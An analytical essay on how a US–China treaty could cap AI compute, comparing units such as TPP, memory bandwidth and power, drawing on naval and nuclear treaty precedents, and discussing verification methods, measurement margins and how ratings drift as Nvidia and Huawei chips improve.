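The new treaty capped the number of heavy cruisers but still let a cruiser with 6-inch guns displace 10,000 tons, so builders shifted again, to light cruisers. Naval Gazing (2019) gives USS *Brooklyn* as an example.

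The London negotiators had no agreed value for one type of cruiser in terms of the other, because the American yardstick of 1929 never became the unit of the deal. They did include one exchange rate, which let the United States give up any of its last three heavy cruisers, of about 10,000 tons each, for 15,166 tons of light cruisers per ship. If it gave up all three, it would have 15 heavy cruisers, the same number as Britain, and 338,998 tons of cruisers in total, compared with Britain's 339,000. The negotiators almost certainly chose 15,166 to make the totals match, not to reflect what either type of ship was worth in battle.

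Warships of up to 600 tons were exempt. Those between 600 and 2,000 tons were also exempt unless they had a gun above 6.1 inches, more than four guns above 3 inches, torpedo tubes or a design speed above 20 knots. A compute treaty could similarly exempt chips with slow arithmetic unless they had fast memory or fast links.

Both treaties excluded fuel when measuring a ship's tonnage, so the extra fuel a navy needed for long range didn't count toward its limit. Leaving link bandwidth out of a compute cap would help Huawei in a similar way, since its customers need more links to make up for slower chips.

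### More to check and more to argue about

Combined limits give inspectors more to verify, but the extra work is small when the limits cover two properties of the same chip. Inspectors count the chips once and multiply by two columns of the ratings table, and the January rule already has laboratories confirm both ratings. Limits on megawatts or on the cables between machines would add much more work, because they need their own instruments and visits. An amendment in the U.S. House (2026) calls for an assessment of Chinese AI chips on at least ten measures, from memory bandwidth to manufacturing cost. That is reasonable for an intelligence report, but a treaty would need an agreed number and a way to check it for each measure.

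Extra ceilings can also make a cap less fair, because identical ceilings favour the side whose chip the negotiators used to set them. If a treaty capped every unit in the first table at the total for a million B300s, the lowest rate would bind and China could keep only 900,000 950DTs, with 22% of the American fleet's BF16 speed. If the treaty used the totals for a million 950DTs instead, the highest rate would bind and the United States could keep only 149,000 B300s, with 61% of the Chinese fleet's BF16 speed.

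One remedy, as in the London treaty, is to give each side different ceilings. The United States could have 54 billion TPP and 8 million TB/s, and China could have 26.3 billion TPP and 12 million TB/s, enough for three million 950DTs. By the earlier calculation of how chips spend their time, this trade is even if a B300 spends about four fifths of its time on work limited by bandwidth and the rest on FP4 arithmetic. The treaty also let navies transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10% of the category that received it. A similar allowance would let each side adjust to new chips without gaining much.

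If the cap uses an index, negotiators have to agree on its weights, and even "equal weights" is ambiguous because the result depends on the reference chip. With the B300 as the reference, a 950DT has 0.16 times the TPP and half the bandwidth. Those ratios average 0.33, so one B300 counts as 3.0 950DTs. With the 950DT as the reference, a B300 has 6.2 times the TPP and twice the bandwidth, so it counts as 4.1 950DTs. China would want the second version, which lets it keep over a million more chips under a cap of a million B300s. The two versions differ because 1 TB/s of bandwidth counts as much as 6,750 TPP in the first and 2,188 TPP in the second. Negotiators should write that value into the treaty directly instead of leaving it implicit in the choice of a reference chip.

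Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root would avoid the problem, because the result is 3.5 whichever chip is the reference. But it would create a loophole for pairs of specialised chips. If one chip has a B300's full TPP and a tenth of its bandwidth, and another has a tenth of the TPP and the full bandwidth, each scores 0.32. The pair then counts as 0.63 of a B300, although together they have 10% more TPP and bandwidth than a B300. Operators can already use separate chips for reading prompts and writing text, and Huawei designed the 950PR and 950DT for that purpose.

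### When two limits are enough

A cap on total TPP is enough if the treaty aims only to limit large training runs, since arithmetic is usually the bottleneck there. If the treaty aims to limit everything a fleet can do, it should also cap total memory bandwidth. Under the roofline model, a chip can't work faster than its arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth allows, so other improvements can only bring it closer to those two limits.

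Capping memory bandwidth as well as TPP removes the largest loophole. Under a cap on TPP alone, the H20 does eight times as much inference per counted unit as the H100. Adding the bandwidth cap lowers that ratio to about one, because the H20's advantage comes from its memory bandwidth. American rules that use a single unit still have this loophole. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule on remote access sets its threshold in TPP alone, so it treats an H200 the same as an H100, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

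The remaining loopholes are smaller. If a chip generating text used half its memory for the model and half for its users' caches, doubling the memory but not the bandwidth would let it hold three times as many caches. It would have to read twice as much data to give every user one more token, so total output would rise by 50% and each user would wait twice as long for each token. No amount of added memory could more than double the output. The gain from faster links is also limited. In the large mixture-of-experts run that Sun and colleagues measured on 910Cs, the chips were computing for 65% of each step, so perfect links could have sped up the run by at most 54%.

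Negotiators could accept gains of that size, particularly as extra memory is expensive and scarce in China. A third ceiling is worth adding only if someone can identify a chip that exists, or would be practical to build, that satisfies the first two and still does much more work than its rating implies. TPP and bandwidth suit a national total better, but MIRI's choice of TPP and memory capacity makes sense for the threshold on small unmonitored clusters. The concern there is a secret run spread over many sites, and memory capacity determines how large a model each site can hold.

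## Checking each quantity from outside and on site

Limits on TPP and memory bandwidth are only useful if each government can confirm the other's totals. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often mix up. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, while in arms control, states check each other against agreed limits, as they would under a mutual compute cap. Arms control checks have ranged from very intrusive inspections under the INF Treaty on missiles to entirely remote sensors for the nuclear test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that each additional check may expose valuable secrets.

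The table shows what each check can establish about each unit. "Close" means an error of up to about 15%, "rough" means the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and "ceiling" means an upper limit on the quantity.

| | Satellites | Utility and trade records | Counting on site | Tests on samples | Monitoring workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the host reveals | nothing | electricity bills, sales of chips and parts | site layout, serial numbers | a few chips and their low-level software | job logs, perhaps code and models |
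| Site power | rough, from cooling equipment | close, but misses on-site generation | exact, with the inspectors' own meter | close, for power per chip | close, for power per job |
| Number of chips | rough, from power | close for imports, rough for domestic chips | exact at declared sites | confirms the type only | active chips only |
| TPP and memory | rough, from an assumed chip type | as for number of chips | exact count, but ratings taken on trust | close, confirms the ratings | little |
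| Die area or wafers | nothing | close, if factories open their books | count × declared area | exact, but destroys the chip | nothing |
| Links and cluster size | nothing | rough, from sales of switches and transceivers | exact for visible cables | close, for link speed | close, for actual traffic |
| Delivered throughput | nothing | nothing | nothing | close, for the test job only | close, for the jobs observed |
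| Training operations | ceiling, from power | ceiling, from power | ceiling, from chips × time | a tighter ceiling | close, if the records are true |

### Finding sites from above

Analysts can't see chips through a data centre's roof, so they look for its supporting equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the distinguishing features, and uses dated images to work out when each building was finished.

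Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these features become less distinctive as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, although the computers would fit in about 2,000 m². Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, so it is unusual for such a small building to have so much cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, with air conditioners of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

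The conclusion that sites above 10 megawatts are mostly detectable rests on a single study, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, because a classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Intelligence agencies, which have better images and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites.

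The same limit in megawatts also allows the two sides different amounts of computing. The next table scales the earlier 100-megawatt sites down to 10 megawatts and assumes 40% utilization in BF16.

| 10-megawatt site | Chips | BF16 speed (exaFLOP/s) | In H100s | Days to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | 5,120 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 11.6 |
| Nvidia B300 | 3,720 | 9.3 | 9,400 | 3.1 |
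| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 16 | 16,200 | 1.8 |

An operator hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents in sites of this size would need 40 sites with 950DTs but only 11 with B300s. China therefore has more reason to worry about small undeclared sites than the United States does, unless the hidden Chinese sites use Nvidia chips.

These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress how uncertain that range is. An operator could hide a site by generating its own power or building underground. Sensors can pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but only when placed nearby, so they are useful for confirming a suspected site but not for searching a whole country.

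A hidden site matters more under a smaller cap. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 10% to a permitted fleet of one million, but only 1.4% to a fleet of seven million.

### How much outsiders have found

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI has located 15% of 20.2 million chips, but this appears to combine figures from two dates. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the 15% refers to 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's later *Largest AI Data Center* gives a share of 26% on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million. Both totals are in H100-equivalents, not chips.

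404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that it may miss some of the many sites below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a significant amount of compute. Clymer's classifier began to fail at 10 megawatts, a tenth of that size, so a systematic search by a government should find much more than Epoch AI does.

Locating a site still leaves its computing capacity uncertain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for its computers, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. By late 2028, it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or about 2,300 per megawatt. Most of the projected growth comes from better chips, which satellite images don't show. An analyst who knew the power but guessed the wrong generation of chip could be wrong by a factor of almost three.

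Utility records would improve the power estimate but wouldn't identify the equipment. A steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a factory, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 American cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

Sales records are better for counting chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. They use that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. The bound is weak for a treaty that allows each side only a million chips, because a hidden cluster could be as large as a side's whole allowance.

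Outsiders can also learn more from trade records about Nvidia's chips than about Huawei's. Nvidia's main suppliers are in several countries, whose governments can see parts of its supply chain, while Huawei increasingly relies on Chinese suppliers. American inspectors would need access to SMIC and the packaging plants to learn as much about Huawei's chips as China could learn about Nvidia's from foreign suppliers.

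### What inspectors can establish

Inspectors inside a building can read labels, count racks and check serial numbers against the declaration. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors then install cameras to confirm that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for data centres, because distributed training lets many small sites work as one and the chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors could start this immediately with existing technology, but the host would have to show them where its chips are and how many it has at each site.

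Chips could also report their own location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that times a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be within about 400 km. An operator can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The method locates a chip's region, but not its building, without a site visit. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the chips would probably need better protection against tampering. Both Nvidia and Huawei would have to support the method, or one side's fleet would be much easier to track than the other's.

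The most useful test is to run an agreed job on chips that the inspectors choose. It confirms the chips' type and grade, which the treaty rating depends on, and a meter on the same circuit shows how much power they use. If 1,000 chips raise the site's draw by 2 megawatts, 10,000 chips doing the same work should add about 20. Inspectors could then convert between power and number of chips for that building without assuming a typical cooling overhead or relying on the maker's rated power.

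Inspectors can check links by following the cables between racks and sending test data over them. This covers more of the fast links in a CloudMatrix 384 than in an NVL72, where most of them are inside the rack. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* discusses network taps and power monitors that could keep collecting data after the inspectors leave.

Continuous data can reveal more than is needed to verify a cap. A power reading every second might show when a training run started and how often it crashed, while a daily average would be enough to compare with the declared number of chips. Daley argues that better AI analysis makes this problem worse, because as it improves at finding violations, it also extracts more secrets from the same readings.

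Inspectors can also interview employees, who might know about a second building that satellite analysts have missed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests questioning staff as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants, and Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well.

### Why training operations are the hardest to check

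Inspectors can count chips accurately without knowing what the chips have been used for, but to count training operations they need evidence of the work the chips did. Power use alone doesn't provide that evidence, because two identical sites may use the same power while one serves users and the other trains a prohibited model.

Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting". The operator records what each chip did, inspectors verify a sample of the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a prohibited run. The amount that can stay unexplained is:

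chip-hours for a prohibited run = cap ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

At 40% utilization in FP8, a run that reaches a cap of 10²⁴ operations takes about 670,000 chip-hours on 950DTs and 154,000 on B300s. Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in ninety days. To rule out such a run, an operator with that many chips would have to account for 96.9% of their time if they were 950DTs and 99.3% if they were B300s. Ordinary faults could use up the remaining time, since restarts in Beam's B300 run reduced throughput by about a seventh.

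The allowance is almost zero for a whole country. If the United States had a million B300s and could spread a run across all of them, it would have to account for 99.993% of their time.

Inspectors would verify the records by re-running parts of declared jobs and comparing the results. If an operator had disguised just enough chip-hours for one prohibited run, and re-running any false record would expose it, inspectors would need about 95 random samples for a 95% chance of detection at the 950DT site, 420 at the B300 site and 42,000 across the million-chip fleet. They would also need a data centre that both governments trusted with their companies' code and models, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. It would probably have to contain both Nvidia and Huawei chips, because different chips round numbers differently and their results may not match exactly.

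Cryptography might reduce how much the operator has to reveal. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, one party can run agreed code on private data and prove to another that the result is valid without showing the data. But these tools aren't ready for a treaty. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably require shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The MIRI draft also requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

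Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, considers a ban on all training easier to verify than a limit on the number of training operations, because inspectors would only have to confirm that chips were running permitted models. A limit would, however, let some training continue.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November, discusses how to turn a policy goal into concrete claims that someone can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. For a compute cap, oversight could mean inspectors and audits, proof could mean cryptographic evidence that a declared job ran, and infrastructure could mean trusted meters or restricted links built into the data centre.

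The choice of unit affects which of these mechanisms a treaty needs. Oversight alone could support a cap on chips, while a cap on training operations would also need proof, infrastructure or both. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, and they want research that both countries can trust. Neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device that only the other has examined.

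### How wide the margin should be

Every measurement has some error, so a treaty has to specify how far above the cap a reading must be before anyone acts on it. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about this for years under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They planned to estimate the size of each other's tests from seismic waves, using a formula based on earlier explosions of known size.

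*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the error to differences in the rock under the test sites. The American formula came from tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the wave. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger. The Americans had seen this effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

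In 1977 an American review panel agreed that readings from Soviet tests needed a correction, but it chose one about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any test. From 1981 to 1990 the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce.

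Some critics thought the correction was wrong. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to make Soviet tests appear legal. The Alaskan result is strong evidence against this, because it showed the need for a correction nine years before the treaty. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) also blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for the geology. But the suspicion was predictable because one government had chosen the correction alone, after the treaty was signed.

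A compute cap could easily repeat the error. If an analyst estimated a Chinese site's speed from its power, using the efficiency of a B300, the estimate for a site full of 950DTs would be 3.7 times the real BF16 speed. The Nevada formula was wrong by almost the same factor in Alaska. The parties should measure the conversion rate for each fleet and agree on it before the cap takes effect, rather than widen the margin, because the error is always in the same direction. The test-ban negotiators had planned something similar, an exchange of data on past explosions, but they made it depend on ratification, and it didn't happen until 1988.

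The margin allows for the remaining random error. Suppose that 95% of readings fall within a factor *F* of the true value and inspectors act only on readings above *F* times the cap. A state exactly at the cap would then cause a false alarm once in 40 readings. The table shows how often a single reading would catch a state that exceeded a cap of 100.

| Error factor *F* | Inspectors act above | Chance of catching 120 | Chance of catching 150 | Chance of catching 200 |
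|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 7% | 21% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 130 | 28% | 86% | over 99% |
| 1.1 | 110 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

An error of only a factor of two is optimistic for computing capacity estimated from satellite images alone. A factor of 1.3 corresponds roughly to the 30% error that the European Commission allows in estimates of training operations. Inspectors who count and test declared chips should have an error smaller than a factor of 1.1, so a cap on TPP could have a much narrower margin than a cap on training.

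Combining methods also improves accuracy. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula under which three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, are together accurate to a factor of 1.5. However, the errors have to be independent, and estimates from satellite images and from electricity bills would both be wrong in the same direction if they were based on the same wrong chip.

On-site measurements have errors too. At a joint experiment in 1988, the on-site method that Washington preferred measured an American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that remote seismic readings gave 140 kilotons. The State Department said the test complied.

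A reading above the margin should therefore lead to an inspection before an accusation. The test-ban treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, and a compute treaty could do the same for a state whose new chips arrive before it has removed the old ones. The margin shouldn't become an extra allowance. If the error factor was 1.3, a state that deliberately held 130 under a cap of 100 would exceed the action level in about half of its readings.

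How many false alarms to accept is a political decision. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban and Washington wanted seven, and Daley points out that seismologists proposed neither number. With an error factor of 1.3, accepting a false alarm in one reading in 10 instead of one in 40 would lower the action level from 130 to 119. The chance of catching a state at 120 would rise from 28% to 53%, but each government would have to admit the other's inspectors about four times as often when it had done nothing wrong.

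## Keeping the unit valid as chips change

Inspectors may measure a fleet to within a few percent, but new chips can make each counted unit represent several times as much computing power within two or three years. Huawei plans a new Ascend generation every year, each with double the computing power of the last. Xu promised 8 petaFLOP/s in FP4 for the Ascend 970, due in the last quarter of 2028. The 960 is ahead of schedule. According to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), the 960DT will go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Lockwood notes that this puts the 960DT three quarters ahead of the original plan.

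### Two generations under a chip cap and a power cap

Suppose a treaty caps each side at either one million chips or 100 megawatts of site power, and each side replaces its whole fleet with every new generation. The American fleet moves from the B300 to Rubin to Feynman, and the Chinese fleet moves from the 950DT to the 960 to the 970.

Two of the table's inputs are guesses. Nvidia has not published Feynman's speed, so the table assumes that Feynman improves on Rubin's speed as much as Rubin improved on the B300's. Huawei has not published power figures for its next chips. Epoch AI expects most of their extra speed to come from putting more silicon in each package, because the 960 uses the same manufacturing process as the 950 and the 970's process will be only about 20% denser. More silicon usually needs more power, so the table assumes that the 960 is no more efficient than the 950DT and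 the 970 is 20% more efficient. Speeds are in exaFLOP/s of dense FP4.

| Cap | Fleet | At signing | One generation later | Two generations later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million chips | United States | 13,500 | 35,000 | 91,000 | 6.7 times |
| One million chips | China | 2,007 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 times |
| 100 megawatts | United States | 557 | 1,400 | 3,500 | 6.3 times |
| 100 megawatts | China | 91 | 91 | 109 | 1.2 times |

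Under the chip cap, both fleets become several times faster, and the American lead grows from 6.7 to 11. Under the power cap, the lead grows from 6 to 32, because Huawei's faster chips would also use more electricity.

The power result is the less certain of the two. If Huawei doubled each chip's speed without using more power, the American lead would end at about 10. It would end at about 13 if Rubin racks draw as much as the higher published estimate and Feynman makes the same smaller gain. Huawei should save some power on links, since its Atlas 960E system uses 5,500 optical units built in beside the chips instead of 48,000 separate optical modules.

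A chip cap could even drift in China's favour for a while. Nvidia plans an intermediate chip, Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI expects it to have between one and two times Rubin's FP4 speed, with a central estimate of 38 petaFLOP/s. If American operators were still using it when the 970 arrived, each of their chips would have 4.8 times the FP4 speed of a 970, a smaller lead than at signing. The starting gap also depends on when the treaty is signed. One Rubin has 17 times the FP4 speed of one 950DT, so a treaty based on the chips on sale this month would start from a much wider gap than the one in the table.

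Under a cap on total TPP, the total speed allowed changes much less as chips improve, because a faster chip uses up more of the allowance. Under a cap of 54 billion TPP, American operators could replace a million B300s with 386,000 Rubins. Their total FP4 speed would stay the same, FP8 speed would rise by 50% and BF16 speed would fall by 31%. Chinese operators who replaced 950DTs with 960s would gain less than 10% in any format.

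The remaining drift comes from the shift to shorter number formats. Over the two generations from the H100 to Rubin, Nvidia's 16-bit speed per chip rose fourfold and TPP rose about ninefold. The fastest dense speed per chip rose almost eighteenfold, because the H100's fastest format is FP8 and Rubin's is FP4. A limit on "peak speed" that doesn't name a format could therefore tighten or loosen by a factor of four, depending on whether inspectors use the 16-bit speed or the fastest one.

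### Where the figure of 5.4 comes from

The claim that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell, which would imply far more drift than the table does, comes from one inference test (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, 2026). CoreWeave, an American cloud company, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack and measured the tokens produced per megawatt at different speeds for each user. Ibarra and colleagues compared the results with their own July 2026 tests of a B300 rack.

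Rubin's advantage was about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens per second for each user, about fourfold at 200 and 5.4-fold at 300. At 300 the older rack was close to its top speed and could serve very few users at once, which inflates the ratio. The tenfold gain that Nvidia advertises comes from the same CoreWeave test, but it is relative to an older Blackwell rack running software from 2025.

Nvidia's claims have kept growing. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a gain of up to 30 times for AI agents that write code. For the previous generation, *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* reports a gain of up to 50 times over the H100's generation, again on DeepSeek-R1. Negotiators who wanted to shrink a power cap as chips became more efficient could defend almost any rate between the 1.7 implied by Rubin's peak BF16 speed and these figures by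 choosing a suitable workload.

### The computer limits that Washington kept raising

The United States has tried for decades to keep a computing unit up to date. In the 1990s it limited exports of fast computers based on their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly criticised these limits. GAO noted that a higher MTOPS rating meant greater raw speed but did not show how fast a machine would run a given application.

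The President revised the limits four times between 1993 and early 2000, and faster changes followed. In December 2000, according to GAO, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 28,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) records that in January 2002 the President announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia, which brought the limit to almost seven times its December 2000 level.

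The government justified the 2002 increase mainly by how widely available such computers were, relying on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. IT World Canada's article on the audit, *GAO*, reports that only one of the ten companies GAO surveyed had such a server. The evidence for the decision came from computer companies that wanted to sell faster machines. GAO said this information was inadequate and called the decision "analytically weak".

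GAO had raised a more basic problem in its May 2000 Senate testimony, *Export Controls* (2000), which said that the government had not clearly explained which security interests it was protecting at each performance level. Without a stated purpose, officials could show that the old limit was commercially inconvenient but not that the new one was safe. A compute treaty should state what its cap is meant to prevent, so that both sides can judge a proposed revision against that purpose rather than against current products.

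MTOPS also failed because it applied to single machines. A second report titled *Export Controls* (GAO, 2000) called the system ineffective because buyers could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a faster one. A cap on a country's total compute avoids this problem.

In 2006 Washington replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, or APP, which it had agreed with other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. APP counts 64-bit arithmetic and gives each type of processor a fixed weight:

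APP = sum over processors of (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. A computer with a peak of 10 trillion operations per second therefore scores 9 if it uses vector processors and 3 if it doesn't. The weights probably differ because vector machines came closer to their peak on scientific work. They work like the discount for delivered performance that negotiators could give the Ascend 910C, but the weights don't expire.

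APP is a poor unit for AI because it ignores arithmetic in 16 bits or fewer, which AI chips use for most of their work. When the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, it had to write a new formula. Officials had dealt with faster computers by raising the limit, but a change in the kind of arithmetic made the unit itself obsolete. All three units rate a computer from its design, without running it.

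### When algorithms improve instead of chips

Better chips change the conversion rate between the two fleets. Algorithmic progress loosens the cap for both, because each fleet then needs less computation to reach a given capability. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. It adds that newer data suggest a much faster rate, but gives no figure.

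If each operation achieves three times as much every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. At tenfold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would match 10²⁷ operations today, which is the prohibition level in the two most permissive drafts. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so even at the threefold rate, its limit would be three to nine times looser on the first day than when MIRI chose it.

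To hold capability steady at the slower rate, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. In a little over four years, the limit would reach 10²², which in the draft is only the threshold for monitoring training. A capacity cap would have to shrink just as quickly, from one million H100-equivalents to 37,000 in three years. Neither government is likely to accept such a reduction for ordinary commercial computing.

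Changing the hardware unit wouldn't account for algorithmic progress, because an H100 has the same speed, memory, die area and power draw before and after its owner finds a better way to train models. A unit of "effective" operations would have to include the quality of each developer's methods. Companies keep their methods secret, and a method may help much more with some tasks than with others. Two developers with identical chips would get different ratings if their methods differed, and a developer's rating could change after it hired a good researcher.

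A treaty can respond by lowering its limits or by restricting algorithms, and the MIRI draft does some of both. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances AI training and allow monitored runs to use only approved methods. The treaty's technical body could also test models trained within the limits to find out how much capability a given amount of computation now produces, then revise the thresholds. This is better than relying on a forecast because, as MIRI explains, the usual scaling laws, which relate computation to a model's error, assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed.

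Some algorithmic progress does change the exchange rate. A better recipe for 4-bit training helps the side with faster FP4 chips, and a method that needs less memory bandwidth helps the side with slower memory. In those cases, negotiators would have to revise the ratings as well as the size of the cap.

### Four ways to update

The first option is to put the ratings and limits in a technical annex that a joint body can revise. In the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, appoints this body's Director-General. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size limit for unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either country can veto it.

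This emergency power covers the size of the limits but not the units. If a new chip made the definition of an H100-equivalent misleading, the technical body could propose a new definition only through the ordinary procedure, where either country could again use its veto. This procedure is a reasonable safeguard, since a new definition could suddenly put a whole fleet over the cap. But it leaves the draft with no quick way to respond to the kind of change that made APP obsolete for AI.

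The second option is a formula that rates every new chip automatically from its specifications, as TPP does. Nobody has to vote, and manufacturers know a chip's rating before they build it. But they can also design around the formula, and it may not cover new features. Ibarra and colleagues describe two such features in Rubin.

Nvidia's Rubin has a new sparse mode, which discards half of the intermediate values in a calculation. The older sparse modes worked on a model's stored parameters, so developers had to retrain the model first, and few did. The new mode requires no retraining. Nvidia has published no data on how much it reduces accuracy, and CoreWeave doesn't appear to have used it. If it works well, Rubin could be up to 43% faster than its dense rating.

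The other feature stores each parameter as a 3-bit index to a short table of 8-bit numbers, and the chip does the multiplication in FP8. These would correctly count as 8-bit operations under TPP. But a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would fit in the memory of about four Rubins instead of the six it needs in NVFP4, and the chips would read less data per token. Neither TPP nor a cap on memory bandwidth would reflect this gain. A formula therefore reduces the number of decisions, but someone still has to revise it occasionally.

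A third option is to schedule reviews. Scher and colleagues propose a conference every three years and say the interval may need to be shorter, as it certainly would for chip ratings. If the treaty came into force this month, Huawei's current plan would put the 960, 970 and 980 on the market before the first conference. A fixed calendar would also have missed the early arrival of the 960DT. It would be better to review ratings whenever a new product appears, and to bar each side from installing it in quantity until it has at least a provisional rating. Conferences would then suit slower questions, such as whether the formula still tracks useful work. The history of other treaties suggests that negotiators shouldn't rely on formal amendments to make these updates. States have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, though they have adapted the Non-Proliferation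 Treaty through reviews every five years.

The last option is to let the ratings expire unless both sides renew them. This stops an old rating from lasting indefinitely, but if the cap lapsed too, the United States would have the stronger position in the talks, because Nvidia's output is much larger than Huawei's. China would have to accept the American terms or face a build-up that it couldn't match. The MIRI draft avoids this by having no end date. It also requires a state that withdraws to remove or disable its large clusters under supervision.

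### Who gains when revision stalls

A veto favours whichever side benefits from keeping the old value, and that side depends on the unit. Suppose a power cap weights each megawatt based on the B300 and the 950DT. American operators who switched to Rubins would get 2.5 times as much FP4 speed from each counted megawatt, so Washington would have good reason to block new weights.

Under a TPP cap, China might be the side that refuses to change the formula. With equal TPP totals, a fleet of 950DTs would have 1.5 times the BF16 speed of a fleet of B300s, and the ratio would rise to 2.2 once China had moved to the 960 and the United States to Rubin. If 16-bit training still mattered, China would want to keep that advantage, while the United States would want a new formula.

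A stalled training limit is different because developers in both countries gain from it. They can train more capable models every year without breaking the rule, and the country with the better algorithms gains more. Neither government would have a commercial reason to lower the limit, although both might have a security reason. The thirty-day emergency change would help little if either government refused to extend it. A company with 10,000 B300s could wait for the old limit to return and then finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in FP8 in about 15 hours.

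The parties could weaken the incentive to stall by choosing what happens when they disagree. If a formula sets each new chip's rating by default, a veto leaves in place a rating based on that chip's own specifications rather than its predecessor's. For training limits, they could agree on a schedule of yearly reductions at signing and require both governments' consent to suspend it, so the limit would keep falling if either refused. The exporters who lobbied over MTOPS faced a similar default, since Congress had 180 days to review each decision to relax the limits. According to a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, they supported a proposal to shorten that period because every month of delay kept the stricter limit in force.
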